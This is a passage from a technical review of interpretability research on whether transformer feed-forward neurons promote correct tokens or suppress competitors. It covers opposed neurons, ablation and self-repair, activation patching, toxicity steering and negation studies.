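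Oh and colleagues trained ungated GELU models with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters on educational web text, mostly with three random starts per size. Their first test asked whether training matches value vectors to input weights at all:

1. Compute how much a small change to the stream alters the layer's output, as a matrix J = Σ_i v_i r_iᵀ, using the gradients at fixed text positions.
2. Compute how similar J is to its own transpose. The score is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the negative of the other. For a single neuron the score is the squared cosine between r_i and v_i.
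3. Keep every vector, but shuffle which value vector belongs to which neuron, and compute the score again. Repeat this 999 times.

The trained models scored higher than all 999 shuffled versions, while untrained models scored within the shuffled range. Training therefore produces the pairing. The score doesn't show the pairing's direction, because squaring a cosine removes the sign.

The sign of a neuron's pairing coordinate shows whether the neuron writes with or against what activates it. In the 405-million-parameter models, 83.2% of neurons opposed what activates them, compared with half before training. Among the 16 neurons per layer with the largest coordinates, which Oh and colleagues call the core, 98.5% did. The 83.2% was measured at only eight text positions, too few to determine the sign for weakly paired neurons. With 4,096 positions, it was about 95%.

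It is less clear how much a model needs its particular pairing of input and output weights. In the smallest models, Oh and colleagues shuffled the value vectors partway through training and then continued training. The value vectors turned to fit their new input weights, while the input weights hardly moved. They tried shuffling at four different times, and for three of these the final loss came within 0.004 nats of the original, although the value vectors had only partly recovered their old directions. Training reliably produces opposed pairs, but a model with a different set of pairs predicts about as well. The researchers leave open why training produces opposed pairs.

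### Released models

The pattern also appears in models that other groups trained. In five replications of the 12-layer GPT-2, the core of any given layer became opposed at about the same point in training each time. Most layers became opposed within the first few hundred steps, when their pairing coordinates were about 1% of their final size, but the first layer took more than 100 billion tokens. In Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the trained pairing scored above the shuffled average in every layer.

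Weights can be very misleading in OLMo-1B, a gated model. In its first layer, only about one neuron in 200 has u and v pointing in opposing directions, which suggests that the layer is almost entirely amplifying, but the pairing coordinate classifies all but one in 200 as opposed. When Oh and colleagues left out the positions with negative gates, the two methods agreed on the sign for at least 90% of the model's neurons.

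This explains part of the difference between older and newer models. Gerstner and Schütze found that enrichment dominates the early-middle layers of gated models, including OLMo-1B. Those neurons reinforce their input when their gates are open, but averaged over ordinary text, many of them work against it, as ungated neurons with opposed weights do. The two classifications describe the same neuron under different conditions. OLMo-1B's last layer is an exception because both methods classify its strongest pairs as amplifying.

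### A census of neurons

Opposition could still be a form of elimination if it lowered the logits of likely tokens. To measure how often this happens, Oh and colleagues examined all 294,912 neurons in their three 405-million-parameter models. At the positions where each neuron fired most strongly, they measured how its output affected its own activating direction, the neurons in later layers and the next-token logits. They expressed the effect on logits as a share of the gap between the two highest logits, with a threshold of 25%. Language models then sorted the neurons into classes based on the measurements and example texts.

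| Family | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| Writes against its own input, is read by later layers, moves logits less than the cut | 71% |
| Moves next-token logits by more than the cut | 8% |
| Nudges logits, but by less than the cut | 10% |
| Specialises in numbers, dates, citations or non-Latin text | 8% |
| Not classified | 3% |

About seven in ten neurons therefore write against what activates them and have little direct effect on the prediction. Only about one in twelve moves the logits enough to pass the threshold, and five in six of those are in the last quarter of the layers.

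The finer classes bear more directly on promotion and elimination. Among the neurons that move logits, the classes for promoters of topic vocabulary, function words and punctuation, and names hold 4.7% of all neurons. The two classes for suppressors hold 1.2%. The remaining classes, such as those for verb forms and pronouns, don't have a direction in their names. So labelled promoters outnumber labelled suppressors by about four to one. This agrees with the 2022 conclusion, although it counts neurons rather than adding up their effects, and a second language model gave the same class only 76% of the time. (It agreed on the broader family in 92% of cases.)

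The share of neurons counted as moving the logits depends heavily on the cutoff. Across all families, 10.6% of neurons exceeded the cutoff of 25% of the gap between the top two tokens. The share would be 16.8% with a cutoff of 20%, and 7.0% with a cutoff of 30%. The census also leaves out small effects that add up. Fifty neurons that each contribute 2% of the gap could together reverse the order of the top two tokens, but none of them would be counted.

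### What opposed neurons do to the prediction

Oh and colleagues also removed opposed core neurons one at a time, recomputed the later layers after each removal, and recorded the correct next token's logit relative to the average token's.

| | 405M model | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed core neurons tested | 381 | 243 |
| Shrink the residual stream on average | 373 | 162 |
| Raise the correct token's logit on average | 167 | 177 |
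| Raise it, with a 95% interval above zero | 40 | 85 |
| Lower it, with a 95% interval below zero | 68 | 15 |

In OLMo-1B, opposed neurons that clearly help the correct token outnumber those that clearly hurt it by more than five to one. In the 405M model the balance goes the other way. Writing against the activating direction is thus compatible with promoting the right answer, and how often the two go together varies between models. (Testing several hundred neurons would produce a few "clear" effects in each direction by chance, but not 85 or 68.)

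In a larger intervention, Oh and colleagues reversed the value vectors of the 16 most opposed neurons in every layer, so that each neuron reinforced what it had been removing. They compared this with reversing other neurons of similar activity and size. Reversing the opposed neurons raised the loss by an extra 0.20 nats per token, or about 22% higher perplexity. It also shifted the predictions towards common tokens by 0.52 on a logarithmic frequency scale. If the scale uses natural logarithms, the typical predicted token became about 1.7 times as common. Reversing strongly amplifying neurons produced no clear shift in frequency.

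Opposed neurons may keep the model from favouring common words when the context supports something more specific. That would be a form of suppression, but of a broad class of tokens, much as with token frequency neurons. The experiment doesn't show whether opposed neurons normally suppress common tokens or promote rarer ones. Reversing a neuron is also a stronger change than removing it, since it subtracts m_i v_i twice instead of once.

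Nearly all core neurons are opposed, and their value vectors favour slightly more common tokens than those of random neurons do. Vocabulary projection therefore implies that reversing them would directly favour rarer tokens, but the output moved towards common ones. The later layers' response evidently outweighed the direct effect. In separate measurements on the core, typically less than a tenth of a neuron's direct effect on the correct token's logit remained after the later layers.

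### Does this contradict the 2022 result?

The removal described here contradicts any claim that feed-forward neurons only add information. Voita and colleagues' token detectors are a counterexample, and opposed neurons are common in every model Oh and colleagues measured. But the 2022 conclusion was about how tokens gain or lose first place in the ranking, and most of this removal doesn't act on the first-place token. The token detectors would affect the 2022 averages only where the current token was still in first place.

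The census suggests that an account based on vocabulary projection describes only a minority of neurons, mostly in the late layers, if only one neuron in twelve has an easily visible direct effect on the logits. Among these neurons, promotion still appears more common than suppression. However, the census models are small and ungated, and nobody has published a comparable count for a large gated model.

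A minority of neurons can also produce most of the effect. The ten largest sub-updates at each event in the 2022 study may come disproportionately from neurons that change the logits, so a count of neurons can't show what fraction of the study's scores reflected real changes in the final prediction.

Neurons that write mainly for later layers are a bigger problem for the 2022 method. Their scores for particular tokens may be incidental, since their effect depends on how later neurons respond. Oh and colleagues found that four layers on, a neuron's influence on later neurons fell to about 60% of what its output alone would predict, and twelve layers on, to about 20%. A neuron that removes a feature in layer 5 might stop a layer-20 neuron from promoting a rival token. The rival would lose because of that removal, but no sub-update would have lowered its logit, so a table of scores would not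 show an elimination.

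## Removing and amplifying feed-forward outputs

To capture effects that pass through later layers, researchers change a component's output while the model runs, let the later layers recompute, and examine the final logits. To remove a component, which is called ablation, they replace its output with zeros, its average over many texts, or its output on a different text (resample ablation). To amplify a neuron, they raise its coefficient and check which tokens' logits increase.

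### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect on a token is the amount its output adds to the token's final logit. Its total effect is how far the logit falls when researchers ablate the component and the later layers' outputs change as a result. Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the logit of "tea" in two models that differ only in how one later feed-forward layer behaves.

| | Attention head | Later feed-forward layer | Everything else | Logit of "tea" |
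|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, intact | +2 | −1.2 | +3 | 3.8 |
| Model A, head removed | 0 | 0 | +3 | 3.0 |
| Model B, intact | +2 | 0 | +3 | 5.0 |
| Model B, head removed | 0 | +1.2 | +3 | 4.2 |

In both models, the head has a direct effect of 2 but a total effect of 0.8, because the later layer makes up for the other 1.2 when the head is removed. Researchers call this self-repair. But only model A's feed-forward layer lowers "tea" in normal use, since model B's is a backup that acts only once the head is removed. Telling the two apart requires measuring the later layer's contribution both before and after the ablation.

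Removing components can affect a token's logit much less than their direct effects suggest. In a GPT-2-sized model he had trained, Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components that contributed most to a predicted token. The token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of those components' direct effects.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

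1. Run the model normally and record each attention and feed-forward layer's direct effect on the token that the model ranks first. The logits are centred, so the comparison is with the average token.
2. Replace the output of one layer with its output on a different prompt, and let the later layers recompute. Repeat this with 15 different prompts.
3. Record the direct effects again and see which layers changed.

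In the examples the researchers examined closely, removing an important attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. They named this after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late feed-forward layers behaved like the one in model A. These layers often lowered the leading token's logit in the intact model, and lowered it less after the researchers removed an attention layer that promoted that token. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the attention and feed-forward responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The feed-forward share of the response grew with depth, and was almost all of it for ablations at layer 23.

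This is stronger evidence of suppression than a count of suppression neurons, because the summed output of a whole feed-forward layer suppresses a token on real prompts. It also agrees with the strongly negative scores Geva and colleagues had found in the last layers of WikiLM and GPT-2.

This finding isn't evidence that these layers eliminate competitors, though. McGrath and colleagues tracked only the model's final answer, which by definition ranked first even after being lowered. Their data would therefore exclude any token that a late layer had displaced from first place. They also didn't report what happened to the runner-up, which the same layers may have lowered just as much.

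### A suppressing neuron in a promoting layer

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They tracked the token that actually came next, which isn't always the model's top prediction. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after they removed a head that had been promoting it.

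They then examined the last feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, a small model with 3,072 neurons per layer. They ablated an attention head in the layer before it, kept the 2% of tokens for which the feed-forward layer compensated most, and picked out the neuron that compensated most for each token. In the intact model, that neuron usually had a negative direct effect on the correct token, and the ablation made this effect less negative. But the layer as a whole almost always had a positive direct effect, often a strong one.

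The layer and a single neuron can have effects of opposite sign because the layer's effect is the sum of its neurons' effects. Suppose the neurons that favour a token add 9 to its logit and the others subtract 6, so the layer adds 3. If an ablation changes only one suppressing neuron's contribution, from −0.8 to −0.3, the layer's total rises to 3.5. The layer promotes the token before and after the ablation, even though the neuron that responded most suppresses it.

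We should also expect to find suppressors among the neurons that compensate for a removed head. Removing the head takes away some of the input that activates later neurons. If a neuron's coefficient falls towards zero as a result, its contribution can rise only if that contribution was negative. Studying compensation is therefore a good way to find suppressing neurons, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how common they are.

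So whether promotion "dominates" depends on what one adds up. In the example, the net effect is +3, so promotion dominates by that measure. But it accounts for only 60% of the total size of the contributions (9 out of 15) and for none of the change after the ablation. The 2022 claim rests on the ten largest sub-updates, which could give yet another answer.

A few neurons produced much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron made up for at least 10% of the removed head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But which neurons compensated depended on the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda suggest a link to suppression neurons. They also warn that many other neurons change slightly in both directions, so the few largest changes can add up to more than the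 whole layer's compensation.

Late feed-forward layers often had a negative total in the Chinchilla model, while the last layer's total was almost always positive in Pythia-160M. The studies differ in model size, type of text and choice of token, and any of these could explain the difference.

### Counterweights in newer models

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested whether later components resemble model A or model B. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each of the four judged whether statements were true or false, and every true statement was paired with a false one that differed in one detail. The score was the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus the average logit of the wrong answer's tokens.

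In each model, one or two feed-forward neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the score. Llama's neuron is in layer 18. Its value vector has "true" and "yes" at the top of its vocabulary ranking and "false" at the bottom, so a positive coefficient both promotes "true" and suppresses "false".

Instead of just removing these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their coefficients along a scale. A dose of 1 is the normal coefficient, −1 is the coefficient on the twin statement, and 0 is halfway between. At each dose, they measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the right answer. (Some were feed-forward neurons and others were parts of attention heads.) Within this range, the contributions were close to a straight line:

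contribution = a + γ × dose

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. The more strongly the core neurons promote an answer, the more the component works against that answer. Of the 81 components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. One neuron in Qwen's last layer contributed −5.7 to the right answer in the intact model and +8.7 after the researchers reversed the core signal strongly enough.

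The contributions changed roughly in a straight line with dose. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A backup that switches on only when the core fails should instead stay flat at first and then bend. The opposition is therefore present in the intact model, and an ablation only releases it. Versions of the models without instruction training responded in the same way, so the opposition doesn't come from that training.

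Attention heads can behave similarly. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Retrieval heads fetch information from earlier in the text. As more of them were removed, the heads that normally suppress copied tokens did so less, and by the tenth removal they had almost stopped suppressing them.

None of this rules out true backups, which are components that matter only after others have been removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) introduces a method for finding them and argues that measurements on the intact model alone can fail to distinguish them from irrelevant components.

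The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 components with a positive slope is weak evidence about feed-forward layers in general, because Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task and chose components whose output weights strongly favour or disfavour words related to truth and falsehood. A negative contribution could also mean that a component raised the wrong answer rather than lowering the right one.

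Their scale also shows that setting a coefficient to zero isn't always a neutral way to remove a neuron's output. Suppose a neuron has a coefficient of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false twin. The midpoint is 4, so the false twin's coefficient is 1 below it, while zero is 4 below it. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement therefore gives later layers a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement does. Some of what looks like the effect of missing information may come from this exaggerated signal.

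### Why late layers might lower the leading token

One candidate explanation is the final normalisation. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so its standard deviation σ falls and all the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the correct token's logit as

change = (σ_before/σ_after − 1) × old logit + (σ_before/σ_after) × change in the head's direct effect

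If the old logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and removing it lowers σ by 2%, the logit drops by only about 0.2 instead of 0.5, even if no later neuron responds. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider the figure rough. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the response in their tests. The figures are compatible because those tests replaced a coefficient with its value on a twin statement, which doesn't necessarily shrink the stream.

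Normalisation can reverse the apparent result of an ablation. Oskin found that removing the main promoters of a prediction in GPT-2 could raise the predicted token's raw logit. He therefore measured damage by a logit difference, the predicted token's logit minus that of its strongest competitor.

But normalisation explains only the recovery after an ablation. It doesn't explain why the late layers in the Chinchilla model lowered the leading token's logit before any ablation, because dividing by a positive number can't turn a positive contribution into a negative one.

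McGrath and colleagues suggested that these layers erase information, perhaps to free up space in the residual stream once earlier layers have used it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2025), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found that adjacent layers counteract each other in five of seven major families of open models, most strongly at punctuation and numbers. But given Dam and Gopalakrishnan's tests of gated models, such counteraction is weak evidence that a layer is erasing a particular token.

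Erasure is a less natural explanation in the last layer. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix use the stream after that, so there is no later layer to free up space for. The suppressing neurons in Pythia-160M and the Qwen counterweight are both in the last layer. If their output helps the current prediction, it must do so through its effect on the logits.

The third explanation is calibration, which means matching a model's confidence to how often it is right. Suppose earlier layers give a token a 90% probability in situations where it is correct only 80% of the time. Lowering its logit by 0.81 brings the probability down to 80% and reduces the model's average loss by about 0.04. The token normally stays in first place, so this suppresses it without eliminating it.

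The calibration hypothesis also predicts that late layers will suppress a token less after an ablation, because a token with less support needs less correction. The erasure hypothesis predicts the same, because there is less to erase, so the main result of the Hydra experiment doesn't distinguish between them. A better test would remove only the negative contributions of late layers, then compare the model's probabilities with how often its predictions are correct. If calibration is the reason for the suppression, the model should become overconfident but rarely change its answer. McGrath and colleagues raised the question of recalibration but left it open.

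Some indirect evidence supports calibration. Entropy neurons show that models can adjust their confidence, although these neurons work mainly through σ. In the 2025 version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad and colleagues renamed their proposed final stage from "residual sharpening" to "residual calibration", but they still describe it as suppressing irrelevant features, which sounds more like erasure. Calibration and erasure may partly describe the same subtraction. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that the residual stream holds a guess at the next token and each layer reduces the error in that guess. On that view, a layer would raise tokens that earlier layers had underrated and lower those they had overrated.

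Calibration seems the best explanation for the suppression in the last layer. Erasure is more plausible in earlier layers, where later layers still read the residual stream. Neither explanation requires the suppression to remove a competing token.

### Steering GPT-2 away from toxic text

Geva and colleagues also tried amplifying neurons. They reasoned that if feed-forward layers work by promotion, turning on harmless value vectors should make GPT-2's text less toxic. They spent less than five minutes searching the vocabulary projections by hand for vectors that favour words such as "safe" and "thank", then set the coefficients of ten of them to 3. In another version, they used Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, to help choose ten vectors by grading their top tokens.

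They then gave the model 1,225 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text, generated 20 tokens after each, and counted a completion as toxic if Perspective API scored it above 0.5. For comparison, they tested two suppression methods. One bans listed words by setting their logits to minus infinity. The other, self-debiasing, adds text that encourages a toxic completion, identifies which words become more likely, and lowers their probability in the real completion.

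| Method | Toxic completions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten vectors chosen by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors chosen with the classifier | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Word ban | 46.9% | not given |

Amplifying ten value vectors, about 0.01% of the total, nearly halved the toxicity rate. This shows that amplifying a few sub-updates is enough to change what the model writes, and that a value vector's top tokens can help predict the change.

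Steering a model by amplifying its neurons doesn't show that it normally chooses tokens by promoting them. In any model with a softmax, raising some logits far enough lowers the probability of all other tokens, even if the model's layers work entirely by elimination. The coefficients were also unusual, since Geva and colleagues describe 3 as relatively high and the neurons no longer responded to the text. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that corrections by later layers help explain why weak steering often fails. If so, a strong intervention can succeed where the same neurons at their ordinary coefficients would have little effect.

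The intervention may not have worked purely by promotion, either. A value vector with polite words at the top of its ranking may have insults at the bottom, and a coefficient of 3 would also lower the insults' scores. Checking this would require comparing the vectors' scores for toxic words with their scores for an average word.

The comparison with the word ban also does not show that promotion is the stronger mechanism. Text can be toxic without containing any banned word, so the ban may have failed because its list was incomplete. Self-debiasing, which also lowers the probability of unwanted words, reduced toxicity 77% as much as the hand-picked vectors did and raised perplexity 61% as much. The vectors chosen with the classifier reduced toxicity by only 5.8 percentage points, so the result depends heavily on which ten vectors one amplifies.

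### Steering towards party names

Ball and colleagues tested amplification in newer models as part of their work on election forecasts. They trained classifiers to recognise each party's positions from the residual stream, then looked for value vectors that pointed strongly along or against the direction a classifier used. These vectors came from layers between roughly the middle of the model and 90% of its depth, so later layers could still cancel their effect.

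Ball and colleagues first tested each vector by reversing its sub-update, replacing m_i v_i with −m_i v_i, and kept the vector only if this lowered the median log probability of the party's name on held-out examples. They then scaled the remaining vectors on 1,280 questions unrelated to politics, such as which ice cream flavour a person would order. This significantly raised the logit of the party's name, while scaling random vectors of the same size had no significant effect.

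The additive account therefore correctly predicts the direction of the effect for these vectors, even though several layers follow them. But in preliminary experiments without the reversal test, scaling had no consistent effect, so a vector's alignment with a party's direction was evidently not enough to predict its effect on the output.

The reversal test also limits what the experiment can show about suppression, because it keeps only sub-updates that typically support the party's name. (A vector that points away from the party can still pass if its coefficient is negative.) Ball and colleagues show that some sub-updates promote a token as the decomposition predicts, but their selection leaves out the ones that could have shown elimination, those that typically work against the name.

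## Case studies with a right answer and a named competitor

Some prompts have one right answer and one obvious wrong one, so researchers can track the scores of both tokens through the model instead of whichever tokens rise or fall. For example, in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary" and the competitor is "John".

### Activation patching

Researchers often study such prompts with activation patching, which copies part of one run of the model into another:

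1. Run the model on a "clean" prompt and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" prompt, which differs in a detail that changes the answer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's output with the stored one and let the later layers recompute.
4. Measure how far the prediction moves towards the clean answer.

They usually report the result as a share of the distance between the two runs:

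effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the same measure, such as the logit difference between the two answers. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. A negative effect means the component's clean output moved the model away from the clean answer.

A patch removes information as well as inserting it. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) patched the sentence about Mary and John, replacing the residual stream at the second "John" with the stream from a prompt that has "Alice" there. In a fully trained Pythia-160M, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" fell from +3.79 to −0.33. A random vector of the same length lowered it to −0.34, so the drop came from removing the information at that position and not from anything specific to "Alice".

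The choice of measure can also change the result. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that in GPT-2 XL, feed-forward outputs at the last token of a sentence's subject looked considerably more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

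### Factual recall as addition

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) gave an early account of factual recall that didn't involve suppression. It studied how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", keeping only those where the correct answer was among the model's top ten tokens, and measured each component's direct effect on centred logits. Some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the logits of facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome", even when the question is about something else. Others attend to the relation and raise the logits of many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" ends up above the other candidates because both kinds of head raise its logit.

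Chughtai and colleagues call this mechanism additive. Several components each raise the correct answer but differ in what else they raise, so their sum favours the correct answer more reliably than any one of them alone. They illustrate this with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to "true" for even numbers, another adds 1 to "true" for multiples of 3, and a constant favours "false" by 1.5. Only multiples of 6 receive both additions, which total 2 and exceed the constant.

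At the end of the prompt, the feed-forward layers raise many countries at once, mostly the same ones for every subject, and raise the correct country less than the others. Suppose the correct answer is "Italy", and the layers add 2 to its logit and 3 to the logit for "Spain". They promote "Italy" relative to the average token but reduce its lead over "Spain" by 1. They would therefore count as promoting the right answer under a centred score and as opposing it under a logit difference. Both descriptions are accurate, because the layers help the model answer with a country but don't help it choose the right one.

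That choice comes from the attention heads that read the subject. Feed-forward layers contribute indirectly. Work that Chughtai and colleagues build on found that early feed-forward layers add facts about the Colosseum to the residual stream at the position of its name, where the heads can pick them up.

### Answers the model has already given

When a question has several right answers, an answer the model has already given can compete with the ones it has yet to give. If a model is listing three cities in a country, for example, repeating the first city would be a mistake. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) tracked the logits of all three answers as models produced such lists.

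From the middle layers onwards, the feed-forward layers promoted all three answers, regardless of what the model had already written. In later layers, both attention and feed-forward layers suppressed the answers already given. The final layers promoted the answers again, especially those the model had not yet given.

This is good evidence that feed-forward layers can eliminate a named competitor, because the study measures the competitor's own logit. It treats positive logits as promotion and negative ones as suppression, so the sign depends on where zero is set, which is arbitrary. But a shift common to all tokens can't explain why an answer already given falls relative to the others. The feed-forward layers probably rely on attention for information about which answers to lower, since they have no direct access to earlier tokens.

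### Negation: suppressing "frog" or constructing "not an amphibian"

In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the rival is whatever would have been right without the "not", such as "frog". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, compared two hypotheses about how a model might avoid it:

- Suppression: the model raises animals in general, then lowers the amphibians.
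- Construction: the model builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which raises animals such as "dog".

The dataset contains 162 questions in four formats each, or 648 prompts, and pairs each prompt with a version without the negation. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer on 95.2% of the positive prompts but only 50.5% of the negated ones. Mistral-7B scored 96.3% and 45.2%. In both models, the "not" moved the logit difference in the right direction in more than 95% of pairs, though often not far enough for the model to prefer the right answer.

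Some of the failures came from later attention layers that promoted the rival. Zhou and colleagues restricted attention from a given layer onwards to the first token and the current one. With the best starting layer, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8% in Llama and 65.9% in Mistral.

To compare the hypotheses, Zhou and colleagues projected the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 to the vocabulary. They had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, search the ten most promoted tokens of each layer for words related to "not Y", such as "solid" for "not gas". It found them in at least one layer in over 80% of examples. When it searched the most demoted tokens in the same way for words related to Y, it found them in just over 30% of examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models use both mechanisms but that construction is more prominent.

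These percentages concern attention. For the feed-forward layers, Zhou and colleagues measured how much each layer in Llama favoured the right answer over the rival, and how much this changed when they removed the negation or restricted attention. Roughly layers 17 to 25 of 32 stood out. They then used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's output as a sum of a few learned directions called latents. They inspected about 50 latents for each of about 20 examples and found 13 readable latents, across 8 examples, that promoted relevant words. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one latent promoted "Windows" and ".exe". The tokens that latents demoted were mostly unreadable, which Zhou and colleagues took as further evidence that construction is stronger.

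### Does readability measure strength?

A list of top tokens shows which tokens a component affects most, but not how much it affects the right answer and its competitor. Suppose a latent raises the scores of ten mammal tokens, including "dog", by 0.5, and lowers "frog" by 2 and ten unrelated rare tokens by 3. Its ten most promoted tokens are all mammals, and its ten most demoted tokens look like noise and don't include "frog". But lowering "frog" accounts for four-fifths of the change in the gap between "dog" and "frog". The most demoted tokens should be harder to interpret anyway, since many negative scores are probably harmless interference.

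The comparison of 80% with 30% has a similar problem. "Not an amphibian" covers far more words than "amphibian", so a list of ten tokens is more likely to contain a match by chance. The annotating model's instructions also allowed words that merely imply the negation, and gave "Remaining" as an example of a match for "not biodegradable". Running the same annotation on the positive prompts would give a baseline. If words related to "not Y" turned up for 60% of those prompts, the 80% would be much weaker evidence.

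The measure used to select the feed-forward layers doesn't separate the hypotheses either. It takes the layer's score for "dog" minus its score for "frog" on the negated prompt, and subtracts the same difference on the positive prompt. A layer gets +2 if the negation makes it raise "dog" by 2 more, lower "frog" by 2, or raise "frog" by only 1 instead of 3. In the third case, the layer promotes the rival less, but it neither suppresses the rival nor constructs the negated concept.

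The readable latents show that feed-forward layers promote suitable alternatives in some cases, but not that this promotion matters more than suppression. Testing that would require the separate centred scores of "dog" and "frog".

### Short-term or long-term?

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked for suppression in the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Most of the paper is about how the model weighs present against future rewards, but this experiment used a simpler classification task. The clean prompt describes a goal, such as cooking a warm dinner for the family, and asks whether it is short-term or long-term. The corrupted prompt substitutes a goal such as becoming a top chef in the city. They wrote 200 pairs, kept the 160 that the model answered correctly, and patched in both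 directions.

At the final token, the largest effect of any feed-forward layer on the logit difference was 0.131, at layer 27, and the largest for attention was 0.308, at layer 24. The average logit difference was about +12.7 for short-term goals and −11.9 for long-term ones, a gap of about 24.6, so these effects amount to roughly 3 and 8 logits.

To separate promotion from suppression, Rios-Sialer and colleagues also measured the log probability of each answer. Attention raised the right answer's log probability much more than it lowered the wrong one's. Yet when they patched the whole residual stream at later and later layers, the wrong answer eventually lost all its probability. They conjectured that late feed-forward layers suppressed it. But patching those layers had only small effects on the wrong answer, some in the opposite direction, and the main feed-forward layers (27, 28 and 31)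 also seemed mostly to promote the right answer. They rejected their conjecture and concluded that the suppression builds up from many small contributions.

### Log probabilities share a denominator

This test is unconvincing because a token's log probability can change even when its own logit doesn't. All tokens share the softmax denominator, so a token's log probability also changes when its rivals' logits change. The problem is worst when one answer holds nearly all the probability.

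Suppose "long" has a logit of 12 and "short" has a logit of 0. A patch can narrow the gap by 4 either by raising the logit of "short" or by lowering the logit of "long".

| Before the patch | What the patch does | Change in log P("short") | Change in log P("long") |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Long" holds over 99.9% | Raises "short" by 4 | +4.0 | 0.0 |
| "Long" holds over 99.9% | Lowers "long" by 4 | +4.0 | 0.0 |
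| Other tokens hold 98% | Raises "short" by 4 | +4.0 | 0.0 |
| Other tokens hold 98% | Lowers "long" by 4 | 0.0 | −4.0 |

If "long" starts out nearly certain, pure suppression of "long" looks exactly like pure promotion of "short", because the log probability of "long" can't fall substantially until another token becomes nearly as likely. A single layer that shifts the logit difference by 3 can't close a gap of 12, so it will appear to promote "short" even if it only suppresses "long".

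The same arithmetic may explain the late suppression that the researchers were looking for, without a separate late suppressor. Patching the whole stream closes the gap gradually, and the wrong answer's log probability collapses only after the gap has closed. If "short" and "long" held all the probability between them, the logit difference alone would determine that collapse. By layer 27, patches towards "short" had covered 84% of the full change in logit difference. The calculation then gives about 70% of the full fall in the log probability of "long", and the measured figure had just passed 75%. For patches towards "long", the calculation gives about 58%, and the measured figure was between 50% and 75%.

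But the two answers can't have held all the probability. For short-term goals, where the model already preferred "short", one patch raised that token's log probability by 17% of its full range. It could not have risen that much if its probability had already been near 100%. The log probabilities therefore contain some information about the mechanism, but how much depends on how certain the model was on each prompt.

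The patch that did this was to the last feed-forward layer, layer 35. Patching in its output from a long-term goal made "short" more likely, and patching in its output from a short-term goal made "short" less likely. When the researchers patched at all positions, this was the only feed-forward layer that consistently moved the logit difference towards the wrong answer. For short-term goals, layer 33 instead raised the log probability of "short" by 31% of the range. Rios-Sialer and colleagues note that normalisation might explain these results. But given what the Hydra experiment found in late layers, one would also expect layer 35 to oppose a leading token.

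Other measures solve parts of the problem. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) notes that raising a probability from 99% to 99.9999% changes the log probability by only 0.01, and recommends log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which change by 9.2. This removes the ceiling, but when two tokens hold nearly all the probability, the log-odds of one nearly equal the logit difference between them. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) reports both logits and probabilities, because a below-average logit can reveal that a component demotes an answer even when the answer's probability and the average token's are both near zero. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used raw logits for this reason in a separate attribution experiment. In the patching experiment, measuring how each answer's logit changes relative to the average token's would separate the two mechanisms.

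### Counting letters

In the studies described so far, the model usually got the answer right or at least responded to the relevant word. Datta and colleagues studied a task that models mostly fail. They gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1", and Llama-3.2-3B gave all three answers about equally often.

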